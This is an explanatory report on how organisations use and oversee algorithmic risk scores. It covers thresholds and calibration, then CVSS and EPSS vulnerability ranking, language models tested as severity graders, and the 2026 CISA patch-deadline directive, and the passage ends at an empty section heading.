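# Human oversight of algorithmic risk scores in organisations

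## What a risk score says and what it leaves to people

A risk score is a number or grade that ranks cases by how likely or how severe a bad outcome is. A model or formula produces it, usually from records of earlier cases. Banks score payments and borrowers, security teams score flaws in software, courts score defendants, and child-welfare agencies score reports about families. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that over 60% of the US population lives in places where such scores inform judges' decisions about release before trial.

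In most of these settings, a person still makes the final decision. Human oversight means arrangements that let people understand, question, change or stop what an algorithm leads an organisation to do.

Making a decision with a risk score involves five steps. Someone chooses the outcome to predict, and a model estimates it for each case. The organisation then sets a threshold, the score above which it acts on a case or sends it to a person. People review the cases above the threshold, and someone decides whether to act. Statistics can settle much of the estimate, but the other steps depend on money, law and judgement, and organisations often take them without recording why.

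### Choosing the outcome

Models learn from records that organisations keep for their own purposes. American hospitals and insurers, for example, record what they bill. Widely used tools meant to find the patients who most needed extra care therefore predicted each patient's future medical costs. Cost is a proxy here, meaning a measurable outcome that a model predicts in place of the one people care about. A sick patient who rarely sees a doctor costs little and so gets a low score. Liu and colleagues do not blame naive designers for this, since billing data were what the institutions had. A proxy can also get worse with use, because a measure stops being a good guide once people are rewarded for changing it (Goodhart's law).

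Earlier decisions also shape the records a model learns from. If a court introduces services that help defendants stay out of trouble, a model trained on older cases will overstate the risk posed by new defendants. The legal scholars Koepke and Robinson call these overestimates "zombie predictions".

A risk score may measure only how likely an event is or only how severe it would be, but risk includes both. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of an AI risk framework that the US standards institute is now revising, defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, defines it as likelihood times impact and warns that a severity score alone doesn't fully describe the risk from a software flaw. A likelihood score alone is also incomplete. A 2% chance of a stolen laptop and a 2% chance of a hospital losing its patient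 records get the same likelihood score, so somebody has to judge how much worse the second would be.

### Ranking and calibration

A model can rank cases correctly and still get the probabilities wrong. Its scores are calibrated if the outcome happens about as often as they predict. For example, the outcome should happen in about one in ten cases with a score of 10%.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) show that a model can rank patients well and still underestimate their risk. They tested ADNEX, a working medical tool that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women, of whom 434 had cancer. The usual measure of ranking, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen woman with cancer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen woman without. ADNEX scored 0.91, where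 random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Yet the group contained 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. Dividing every probability by 100 would not change the AUROC, but even the women at extreme risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

A team that reviews the fifty highest-scoring cases each week, whatever their actual risk, only needs the score to rank cases well. A team deciding whether a 4% risk justifies an expensive step needs the score to be calibrated, meaning that about 4% of the cases scored at 4% turn out to have the outcome. A good AUROC does not show that a score is calibrated, because it measures only ranking.

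### Setting the threshold

The simplest rule for a threshold comes from weather forecasting, where it dates from the early twentieth century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, explains it for someone who faces a possible bad event, such as ice on a road. Acting costs C whether or not the road freezes. Not acting costs nothing if the road stays clear and L if it freezes, so with a probability p of ice it costs p × L on average. Acting is cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C divided by L.

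Richardson assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. Often it prevents only part, and then L has to be the avoidable loss, the amount that acting would save. The right threshold is the cost of acting divided by the avoidable loss.

Suppose two companies run the same software, and a well-calibrated model gives each a 5% chance that attackers will break in through a certain flaw. Fixing the flaw costs either company $2,000 in downtime. A break-in would cost the first company $100,000, all of which the fix would save, so the fix is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 2%, and the company should go ahead. The second company would lose $20,000, so its threshold is 10% and it should spend the money elsewhere. If the fix turned out to stop only a quarter of break-ins, the first company's avoidable loss would drop to $25,000 and its threshold would rise to 8%, so it should hold off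 as well, even though the score would still be 5%.

The ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it would prevent (C/L) varies widely in practice. Richardson collects estimates from earlier studies of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Under the rule of acting when the probability of harm exceeds C/L, a 5% chance of harmful weather is enough for the raisin grower to act, but not the road authority. Richardson concludes that choosing a suitable threshold requires knowing the user's own ratio, and the rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated.

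The same logic holds in machine learning, where *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) derives the best threshold from the value of each combination of decision and outcome. The usual cut-off of 0.5 is best when both kinds of error are equally harmful and both kinds of correct decision are equally valuable, which is rarely the case in medicine. For ADNEX, doctors from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a woman who has cancer. At 5% the figure is nineteen, and at 40% it is one and a half. Doctors who agree about a patient's chance of cancer can still disagree about surgery, because they weigh the two kinds of error differently.

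In practice, the origins of thresholds are often less clear. The Public Safety Assessment is a US pretrial tool, and a matrix that turns its scores into recommendations circulates widely among courts. Liu and colleagues remark that it is unclear where the matrix's thresholds came from.

The rule also minimises only the average loss, which is a limitation for any organisation that one terrible month could ruin. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) analyses a hazard that strikes on one day in thirty and costs a tenth of the potential loss to guard against. Average losses were lowest when the warning system raised false alarms on 8% of the harmless days, but keeping extreme monthly totals down required a rate of 23%. Someone who fears the worst case more than the average therefore has good reason to act on lower scores than C/L implies.

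Many organisations skip the calculation and set the threshold by how many cases their staff can handle, so the tool's performance depends partly on staffing. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) compared screening more people with predicting better as ways to find more of the people at risk. In their mathematical model, a small increase in screening capacity helps at least as much as an equally small gain in explained variation, provided that the predictor explains between 15% and 85% of the variation in outcomes and the agency can screen no more people than the at-risk group contains. They found the same pattern in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, and larger increases in capacity had an even greater advantage. They note that the relative costs of the two options could reverse the choice. They also treat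 a false alarm as harmless, which is reasonable for an offer of job support but plainly wrong for a night in jail or an investigation of a family.

### What reviewers receive

An alert is a case that a system passes to a person because it crossed a threshold or matched a rule. Recall is the share of real cases that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. When real cases are rare, a system can have high recall but low precision.

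If a tool with 80% recall screens 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real, it flags 80 of the real cases and misses 20. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless cases. Reviewers therefore receive 575 alerts, of which 80 are real. Precision is 14%, and about six in every seven alerts are false.

At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, almost the same number as in the example, and 414 of them had cancer, a precision of 72%. Its false-positive rate was far worse than the example's, because it flagged 164 of the 460 women with benign tumours, or 36%. Its precision was still high because nearly half the women in the study had cancer, compared with one case in a hundred in the example. A tool that does well in a specialist clinic may therefore produce mostly false alarms in a general population.

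Whether 14% is acceptable again depends on costs. Reviewing all 575 alerts is worthwhile if finding one real case saves more than about seven reviews cost, and many uses would easily meet that condition. But this calculation leaves out how repeated false alarms affect the people reading them. Many American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one outside evaluation, it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Liu and colleagues point to alert fatigue as a further harm, since tired staff may stop responding to correct warnings too.

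### Review and action

Organisations do not need to send every flagged case to a person. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) uses two thresholds to determine when human review is worth the cost. Suppose a review costs $50, missing a real case costs $1,000 and acting wrongly costs $200. Below a score of 5%, the expected cost of letting a case go is less than $50, so the system can clear it. Above 75%, the expected cost of acting wrongly is less than $50, so the system can act without review. People review the cases in between. The proof requires a calibrated score and makes the strong assumption that reviewers never make mistakes.

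An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from what the score or its recommendation implies. An override is good when it brings in information the model didn't have, such as a phone call that explains an odd payment, and bad when it replaces a sound estimate with a hunch. An organisation therefore learns little from its override rate alone. A rate near zero could mean that the tool is excellent or that staff have stopped checking its scores.

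Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Trust in the machine is one reason for it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes operators who let a recommendation stand because they fear the consequences of overruling one that later proves correct. Barot (2024), in *Believing or doubting*, a review for the French data protection authority, adds that very short deadlines make people more likely to follow the algorithm's suggestion. Barot also describes the opposite habit, in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake reject it even where it makes fewer mistakes than they do. In one large trial, employment caseworkers who received a tool's recommendations on job programmes mostly ignored them.

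Even a correct, properly reviewed score helps only if it leads to an action that works. American courts use the same pretrial predictions to decide on detention and on supervised release. Detention largely prevents new offences before trial but takes away defendants' liberty, while the evidence on supervision is mixed. Because the two decisions differ in the harm they cause and the harm they can prevent, there is no reason for them to share a threshold. In education, a study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out suggested that it had little or no effect on their success, whereas a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that an advising programme using student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points.

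### What the score lacks

NIST describes risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, and leaves each organisation to set its own. A score usually lacks three things that this requires:

- **Strategy:** a bank chasing new customers may accept fraud losses that a bank repairing its reputation would not.
- **Regulatory exposure:** a missed case can bring a fine or the loss of a licence on top of the direct damage.
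- **Operating conditions:** the cost of acting today depends on who is on shift, how long each case takes and which systems have to stay running.

A reviewer looking at a single case can sometimes make up for these gaps, but only in that case. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) uses "human oversight" in this narrow sense, to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm makes a particular prediction. Green surveys 41 policies that call for such oversight and finds that most research suggests people cannot do it reliably. Green argues for institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human checks work, and win public approval.

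The two kinds of oversight catch different faults. A judge can set aside one recommendation, but cannot easily notice that the model predicts the wrong outcome or that its threshold suits a different court. In the example of 10,000 cases, the reviewers never see the 20 real cases that the tool missed, because those cases raise no alert. To find them, someone has to sample cases below the threshold or follow up outcomes later.

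The eight cases that follow come from fields with enough documentation to trace how people used the scores. In some cases a wrong decision harms the organisation that uses the score, and in others it harms a defendant, a patient or a family.

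## Software flaws: ranking by severity and by likelihood of attack

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker read data, change it or stop a system from working. Each publicly known flaw gets a CVE number, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST, lists them all. Few organisations can fix every new flaw at once, because each fix takes staff time and may mean taking a system offline. Security teams therefore rank flaws, often using one or both of two free public scores. CVSS grades how severe a flaw is, and EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to use it within 30 days.

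### How CVSS grades a flaw

FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer security response teams, owns the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Under version 3.1, an analyst rates a flaw on eight base metrics, and a fixed formula turns the ratings into a base score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high and scores of 9.0 or more as critical. The base score reflects a reasonable worst case across all the places where the software might run.

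A flaw in n8n, an open-source program for automating workflows, shows how the grading works. GitHub published it as CVE-2025-68613 on 19 December 2025. According to the official record, MITRE's *n8n Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Expression Injection* (2025), a logged-in user configuring a workflow could make the server run code they chose. GitHub and the NVD's analysts both graded the flaw, and they agreed on seven of the eight questions. The analysts' answers appear in Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-68613* (2025).

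| Base metric | Question | Answer for the n8n flaw | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close must the attacker get? | Any network connection will do | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | No (low complexity) | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | An ordinary account (low) | 0.62, or 0.68 if scope changes |
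| User interaction | Must somebody else do something first? | No | 0.85 |
| Scope | Does the damage cross the program's security boundary? | GitHub: yes. NVD: no | Changes the formula |
| Confidentiality | How much can the attacker read? | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity | How much can the attacker alter? | High | 0.56 |
| Availability | How much can the attacker shut down? | High | 0.56 |

Using the NVD's answers, the formula multiplies the first four weights together and then by 8.22, which gives 2.84 for ease of attack. The three damage weights combine to 1 − (1 − 0.56)³, or 0.915, and multiplying that by 6.42 gives 5.87 for damage. The ease-of-attack and damage scores add up to 8.71, which the formula rounds up to 8.8, a high score.

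GitHub's answer on scope raises the weight for privileges to 0.68, changes the formula for damage and multiplies the total by 1.08. The result is a critical score of 9.9, although GitHub's own entry lists 10, which does not match its answers. A single judgement about a security boundary therefore raised the score by 1.1 points and moved the flaw into a higher severity band.

The weights in the CVSS formula come from expert opinion. FIRST's working group sorted real flaws into severity bands and then, with the accountancy firm Deloitte & Touche, adjusted the formula until its results roughly matched those bands. FIRST mentions no data on actual attacks in its account of this work. The NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS is "not a measure of risk".

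FIRST expects users to adjust the base score for their own systems. The official record for n8n lists restricting the program's operating-system privileges as a stopgap. If a company did this and its analyst judged that an attacker could now have only a low impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, the NVD's 8.8 would fall to 6.3, a medium score. The NVD publishes only base scores, so each company has to make this adjustment itself.

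### What EPSS estimates

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a machine-learning model that estimates every day, for each published flaw, the probability that someone will observe attackers using it in the next 30 days, according to CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro*.

Intrusion detectors and decoy systems record which flaws attackers try to use, and the model is trained to link those records to features of each flaw. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, say these features include the flaw's description, its references and any published attack code. Empirical Security, the company that builds the model, says in *Introducing EPSS v4* that the data also include malware activity, reports from a bug-bounty platform and mentions on hundreds of websites. The company collects evidence of attacks on about 12,000 different flaws each month.

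EPSS scores can change quickly as evidence arrives. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, traced the n8n flaw through archived data and found that its EPSS score rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 63.8% at 30 days. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no attacks, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-68613 (GCVE-0-2025-68613)* (2025). By early March 2026, CISA's entry read "active". The severity score used in the study's ranking meanwhile fell from 9.9 to 8.8 in the first weeks after publication, because the NVD's score became available and took precedence over GitHub's.

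An EPSS score is the chance that a flaw will be attacked anywhere in the world. The rule of acting when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of acting divided by the avoidable loss needs a different number, the chance of a break-in at one particular company. Suppose a flaw has an EPSS score of 10%, and two companies that run the affected program each have a threshold of 2%. The first runs it on an isolated internal server and puts its chance of a break-in at one in twenty once attacks begin. Its own risk is 0.5%, so it can wait. The second runs it on the open internet and puts that chance at one in two. Its risk is 5%, so it should fix the flaw now. In each case, somebody who knows the company's systems has to estimate the chance of a break-in once attacks begin, because EPSS doesn't include it.

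Version 5 of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the company improved its modelling methods and its tool for finding published attack code, and recalibrated the probabilities. The company measures how well the model ranks the flaws that attackers use above the rest. Guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. On the same data from May 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633. That is a substantial gain in ranking, but the announcement gives no figure for calibration, which matters more to anyone who uses the probabilities in a calculation like the one above.

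Empirical Security's main argument for EPSS is that it saves work. In its comparison for version 4, fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more meant fixing 50.7% of all scored flaws, including 74.6% of those that attackers used in the following 30 days. An EPSS threshold that covered about the same share of attacked flaws required fixing only 6% of all scored flaws, and precision (the share of fixed flaws that attackers used) rose from about 6% to 47%. The comparison included old flaws, and it is fairly easy to predict that attackers will use a flaw next month if they have used it for years. Teams also need to rank flaws that appeared only weeks ago, for which there is much less evidence.

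### A test with a fixed budget

Martinuz and Ceravolo, of the University of Milan, tested both scores on two cohorts of new flaws, one published from 17 March to 31 December 2025 and the other in the first three months of 2026. They assumed that a team had time to examine only 5% of the flaws.

For each flaw, they used archives to reconstruct the CVSS and EPSS scores from 30 days after publication. Later scores would have included hindsight, because EPSS rises once attacks begin. They then removed every flaw already on CISA's list of flaws known to be under attack, which also sets patching deadlines for US federal agencies. They ranked the remaining flaws once by CVSS and once by EPSS, took the top 5% of each ranking, and counted how many of these CISA added to its list over the next 180 days.

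| | 2025 cohort | Early 2026 cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws ranked | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Places on each list (5%) | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws that CISA later listed as exploited | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, on the CVSS list | 5 | 4 |
| Of these, on the EPSS list | 16 | 3 |
| Of these, on neither list | 21 | 6 |

Choosing 5% of the flaws at random would have caught, on average, two of the 40 in the 2025 cohort. The CVSS list did somewhat better, and the EPSS list did much better. In early 2026 the CVSS list caught one more than the EPSS list, but with only 11 cases to find, that difference is no evidence that either score is better.

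Precision was very low for both scores. Even the 2025 EPSS list held only 16 later-exploited flaws among 1,919, or 0.8%, compared with 47% in Empirical Security's own comparison. Much of the gap arises because the study counted flaws on CISA's list, which is far shorter than the company's record of attack activity. A flaw missing from CISA's list may still have been attacked. EPSS also predicts attacks over 30 days, while the study allowed 180 days for a listing. The study used only version 4 of EPSS, so it does not show how version 5 would perform.

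In the 2025 cohort, a team that worked through both lists would have examined 3,570 different flaws and still missed 21 of the 40 that were later exploited. When Martinuz and Ceravolo doubled the budget to 10%, the results improved only a little. The EPSS list included 20 of the exploited flaws instead of 16 in 2025, and still included only three in early 2026.

Many attacks also came too early for a monthly review. CISA had listed 70 flaws from the 2025 cohort by the seventh day after publication and 92 by the thirtieth, and it listed 40 more over the next 180 days. More than half of the listings therefore came within about a week. A ranking made at seven days could catch 60 later-exploited flaws, 20 more than one made at 30 days. The EPSS list included 23 of the 60 and the CVSS list included 14. A team that waits a month for better scores cannot act early on some of the most important flaws.

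### How ties fill the list

Most places on the CVSS lists depended on publication date as well as severity score. In the 2025 cohort, flaws scoring above 9.8 took 241 of the 1,919 places. The remaining 1,678 places had to be filled from 3,743 flaws that scored exactly 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo had decided in advance to break ties by publication date, earliest first, so the date settled 87% of the places on the list.

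The crowding at 9.8 follows from the formula. A flaw gets 9.8 if an attacker can easily use it over a network, without an account or anyone else's help, and can do high damage on all three counts within one security boundary. Nearly one in ten flaws in the 2025 cohort had that score. CVSS scores also run from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, which allows at most 101 values. EPSS probabilities have much finer steps, so no more than 19 flaws ever tied at the cut-off on an EPSS list.

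Six of the 40 later-exploited flaws in the 2025 cohort were in the tied group, and the date rule put two of them on the CVSS list. Other ways of breaking the tie could have put anywhere from three to nine later-exploited flaws on that list. The EPSS list had 16, so its advantage in that cohort does not depend on the tie-breaking rule.

In early 2026, the tie-breaking rule determined whether CVSS or EPSS came out ahead. The rule filled 589 of the CVSS list's 758 places from 1,434 tied flaws, taking the oldest first, and the places ran out among flaws published on 11 February. Four of the tied flaws were later exploited. Three were published before that date and made the list, but the fourth was published on 11 March and did not. This gave the CVSS list four later-exploited flaws, one more than the EPSS list. Depending on how the tie was broken, the CVSS total could have ranged from one to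 five, and random choice would have given 2.6 on average, slightly below the EPSS list's three.

A team with fixed capacity may honestly tell its managers that it follows the score, when a tie-breaking rule actually decides most of its list. That rule could be deliberate, or it could be a spreadsheet's default sort order that nobody has thought about. It can also have a clear bias, as the flaw of 11 March shows. Taking every flaw that scores 9.8 or more would avoid the need to break ties, but the 2025 list would then grow from 1,919 flaws to 3,984. Martinuz and Ceravolo recommend that teams state their tie-breaking rule alongside the score they use, and they give the same advice for automated patching.

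Human judgement is also useful for choosing among flaws with tied scores. Somebody on the team may know which of the affected programs face the internet, which hold customer records and which can restart overnight without trouble. Using that knowledge doesn't override the score, because the score doesn't rank any of the tied flaws above another.

### Disagreement over the same flaw

Ranking flaws by EPSS instead of CVSS changes most of the list. In the 2025 cohort, the two lists shared only 268 of their 1,919 flaws.

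Hellsten and colleagues, at Aalto University and the defence company Lockheed Martin, compared four systems on software flaws in a power-grid network modelled on the Ukrainian one that attackers disrupted in 2015. The systems were CVSS, EPSS, SSVC (which sorts flaws into categories of action) and IronMiner (Lockheed Martin's own threat score).

Even versions 2 and 3 of CVSS scored the same flaws differently, by 1.5 points on average and 5.7 at most across 113 flaws. The two versions ranked the flaws in a similar order, however, with correlations of 0.86 for ease of attack and 0.82 for damage (1 means an identical ranking). Changing versions would therefore affect a team that fixes the fifty highest-ranked flaws less than a team that fixes every flaw scored above 7.

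EPSS and IronMiner, which both use evidence of attacks, also ranked flaws similarly, with a correlation of 0.77. Their correlations with CVSS were only moderate. The sample is small and comes from one network, and three of the researchers work for the owner of one of the four systems. But Hellsten and colleagues also summarise an earlier comparison with a similar result. Koscinski and colleagues ranked 600 Microsoft flaws from 2024 by four systems, and only five flaws made the top 100 in all four.

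CVSS and EPSS scores can disagree without either being wrong, since a severe flaw may attract no attackers. Disagreement between people answering the same CVSS questions is harder to justify. Hellsten and colleagues cite Wunder and colleagues, who surveyed 196 professional CVSS users and found that they disagreed with one another and even with their own earlier answers, largely because definitions were ambiguous. One of the worst definitions was that of scope, the question on which GitHub and the NVD disagreed about n8n.

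A flaw also looks more serious over a longer period. The median EPSS score in the 113-flaw sample was 3% for the next 30 days. Hellsten and colleagues extended the forecasts to a year by assuming that each flaw's monthly chance stays constant, which raised the median to 35%. The n8n flaw shows how rough that assumption is, but a team that puts off a low-scoring flaw for months runs a much larger risk than any single 30-day score reflects.

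Hellsten and colleagues suggest combining severity, likelihood and urgency into one weighted number. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the weights and that different weights can produce substantially different rankings. Somebody would still have to judge how much severity should count relative to likelihood, and a combined score would make that judgement harder to see.

### Language models as graders

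Grading flaws by hand is slow, and some companies are considering using language models instead. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a platform where outside researchers report flaws for a reward. For each report, the researcher and the software's vendor had already agreed on a full set of CVSS answers. With prompting alone, the best models put 49.58% of the reports in the right severity band. Always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.17%. Extra training on earlier reports raised the best result to 56.25%, but Feng, Li and Zhang chose that set-up by its performance on the test reports, so the figure is optimistic.

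The errors were mostly in one direction. Every model, under every style of prompt, graded at least 45% of the reports too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. Feng and colleagues trace this to three habits:

- The models treated damage that a flaw could lead to as damage that the report had demonstrated.
- They took serious damage as a sign that an attack had crossed a security boundary.
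- They filled in missing details with the worst case.

The reports encourage the first habit, because their writers usually earn more for severe flaws. The third habit is also the NVD's stated policy when vendors withhold details, and its analysts give a flaw published with no details at all a score of 10.0. Scores that are too high, whoever assigns them, add to the thousands of flaws at the top of the scale that CVSS already fails to separate.

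*Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias in four models' answers to SSVC's questions about 384 flaws. All four overstated risk more often than they understated it. Only Gemini's answers led to the right recommendation more than half the time.

The models in both tests are old by the standards of late 2026. Feng and colleagues used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, among others, and Al Haddad and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Today's models may well do much better. Feng and colleagues cite a study of more than 31,000 published flaws in which GPT-5 answered about 79% of the individual CVSS questions correctly. But each score depends on eight answers, so many scores could still be wrong. If the errors were independent, all eight answers would be right for only about 15% of flaws. Errors probably cluster on the harder flaws, though, which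 would make the true share higher.

Better models will not solve every problem, because the correct answer is sometimes disputed. Feng and colleagues examined four reports closely, and for three of them, two published ratings of the same flaw disagreed. One report showed only that a user could change an email address without entering a password. A frontier model inferred that an attacker could take over the whole account, which was not in the report, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers rewrote the report to separate its author's claims from the author's observations, the same model scored the flaw 4.2. Clearer reports may therefore help both people and models.

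Researchers know much less about how analysts work with these models. Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, reviewed 23 studies from 2024 to 2026, none of which had tested the models' explanations on human analysts. They recommend using the models to gather evidence and leaving the scoring and ranking to people. People readily accept a machine's output, so a fluent explanation might make a wrong grade harder to catch.

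### Fewer official scores and many more flaws

Until April 2026, NIST aimed to analyse every flaw submitted to the NVD and add its own severity score, even where the organisation reporting the flaw had supplied one. It ended both practices on 15 April (NIST, 2026). Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. NIST's staff analysed almost 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but were still falling behind.

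The NVD still lists every flaw, but its analysts now prioritise three groups. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), these are flaws on CISA's list of exploited flaws, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software the government classes as critical. Neither the remaining flaws nor the backlog from before March 2026 has a scheduled date for analysis, though users can request analysis of a particular flaw by email. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws.

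CVSS rankings already depended heavily on scores from outside the NVD. Martinuz and Ceravolo used a score from the NVD's own analysts for only 19.6% of the flaws in their 2025 cohort, and one from another organisation, such as a software supplier, for 62.8%. The remaining 17.6% had no usable score 30 days after publication. When the researchers discarded the scores from other organisations, the number of later-exploited flaws on the CVSS list fell from five to one for the 2025 cohort, and from four to none for early 2026.

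NIST's decision makes security teams rely more on these outside scores, and often leaves them without a second score for comparison. For n8n, the second score changed the severity band. A supplier could also have an interest in underrating its own flaws, although in that case the NVD's score was lower. Martinuz and Ceravolo advise teams to record who assigned each score, which at least lets a reviewer see when two flaws with the same score were graded by different organisations.

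The number of flaws is still growing. Infosecurity Magazine reports 48,171 for 2025 and quotes a Cisco engineer's forecast of 70,135 for 2026. The forecast may be too low because it leaves out the effect of AI models that Anthropic and OpenAI had just announced for finding and fixing flaws on a large scale.

A team that can examine 2,400 flaws a year could have covered 5% of those published in 2025. If 70,135 new flaws were published in a year, the same team would cover about 3.4%.

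## Patch deadlines: the 2026 US federal directive and a company's own priorities

A security team that cannot fix every flaw has to decide how long each one can wait. CISA now sets those limits for US federal civilian agencies. On 10 June 2026 it issued *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive that federal law requires those agencies to follow. The directive gives each flaw on each system a deadline, which ranges from three days to whenever the system next has a major upgrade. Agencies have to meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026. The directive exempts national security systems and some military and intelligence systems. It does not bind private companies, though CISA encourages them to adopt it.

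The order replaced two older directives (CISA, 2026). The 2019 directive covered systems reachable from the internet. The 2021 directive covered flaws that attackers were already using, and it came with the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which Martinuz and Ceravolo used to test CVSS and EPSS. Under the 2021 directive, agencies had two weeks to fix recent flaws on the list and six months to fix older ones, according to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from Tenable, which sells flaw-scanning software. A listed flaw therefore had the same deadline on an isolated test machine as on a public website. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline (SecurityWeek, *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*).

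### Four questions and sixteen combinations

The new deadlines depend on four questions:

- **Exposure:** can strangers reach the system over a public network such as the internet?
- **Known exploitation:** is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- **Automation:** can attackers reliably automate every step from finding a target to breaking in?
- **Control:** would a successful attack give total control of the software (or reveal everything on the system), or only partial control?

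Four questions with two possible answers each make 16 combinations. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the directive's deadline for each combination. The deadlines are rearranged here as a grid.

| | Not in KEV, partial control | Not in KEV, total control | In KEV, partial control | In KEV, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, not automatable | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
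| Not exposed, automatable | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days + forensic triage |
| Exposed, not automatable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + forensic triage |
| Exposed, automatable | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days + forensic triage |

Forensic triage is a quick search for signs that attackers have already broken in. Deadlines are counted in calendar days, so if CISA lists a flaw on a Friday evening, the weekend counts toward the deadline.

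Several summaries get the three-day group wrong. Tenable's guide includes every KEV flaw that gives total control, but such a flaw gets 14 days if the system is not exposed and attackers cannot automate the attack. Automox, a patching company, warns readers against counting "yes" answers, because the combination decides the deadline. Yet Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, described the three-day group by such a count, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. If total control counts as a "yes", Butera's rule matches the grid, because all five combinations with three or more "yes" answers get three days and no others do.

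The longer deadlines depend on which answer is "yes", not just on how many are. A flaw whose only "yes" is its place in the KEV catalogue gets 14 days, and one whose only "yes" is exposure or automation gets 60. A flaw whose only "yes" is total control can wait for the next upgrade. Carpenter (2026), in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*, points out that CVSS plays no part in the deadlines, although many teams had tied their own deadlines to it. Nor does EPSS.

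The grid comes from SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), which Carnegie Mellon University developed. An SSVC decision tree consists of a few questions, each with a few possible answers, and every path through the tree ends in an action. CVSS produces a number, and somebody then has to decide how many days to allow for fixing a flaw scored 7.5. The designers of an SSVC tree make that decision in advance, and anyone who disagrees with a deadline can see which answer led to it. However, the groups are coarse, so the tree doesn't help a team with forty flaws due in three days decide which to fix first.

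### Who answers the questions

Agencies have to work out for themselves whether a system is exposed. CISA has committed to publishing the other three answers for every flaw with a CVE number, but its coverage was far from complete when the directive came out. In *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, Garrity puts that coverage at 45.8% of flaws, which would leave agencies to judge automation and control themselves for more than half. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells a more complete set of answers and so gains from drawing attention to the gap. But Carpenter also found that SSVC data had never covered all flaws, and that few commercial scanning tools could use the data.

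When an answer is missing, the deadline depends on what people assume. Suppose an exposed system has an unlisted flaw that would give attackers total control, and nobody knows whether they can automate the attack. The agency has three days if it assumes they can, and 14 if it assumes they can't. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, tells providers to assume automation unless they have evidence against it. According to Automox, CISA similarly treats a system as exposed unless the agency can prove otherwise.

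The KEV catalogue has a different weakness, because CISA can list a flaw only after it learns of an attack. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, criticises the accompanying guidance for not covering flaws that attackers are using but CISA has not yet listed. For an automatable flaw that gives total control of an internal system, listing cuts the deadline from 60 days to three. An agency that waits for the listing may therefore keep to the 60-day deadline for weeks while attackers are already using the flaw.

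### No question about the mission

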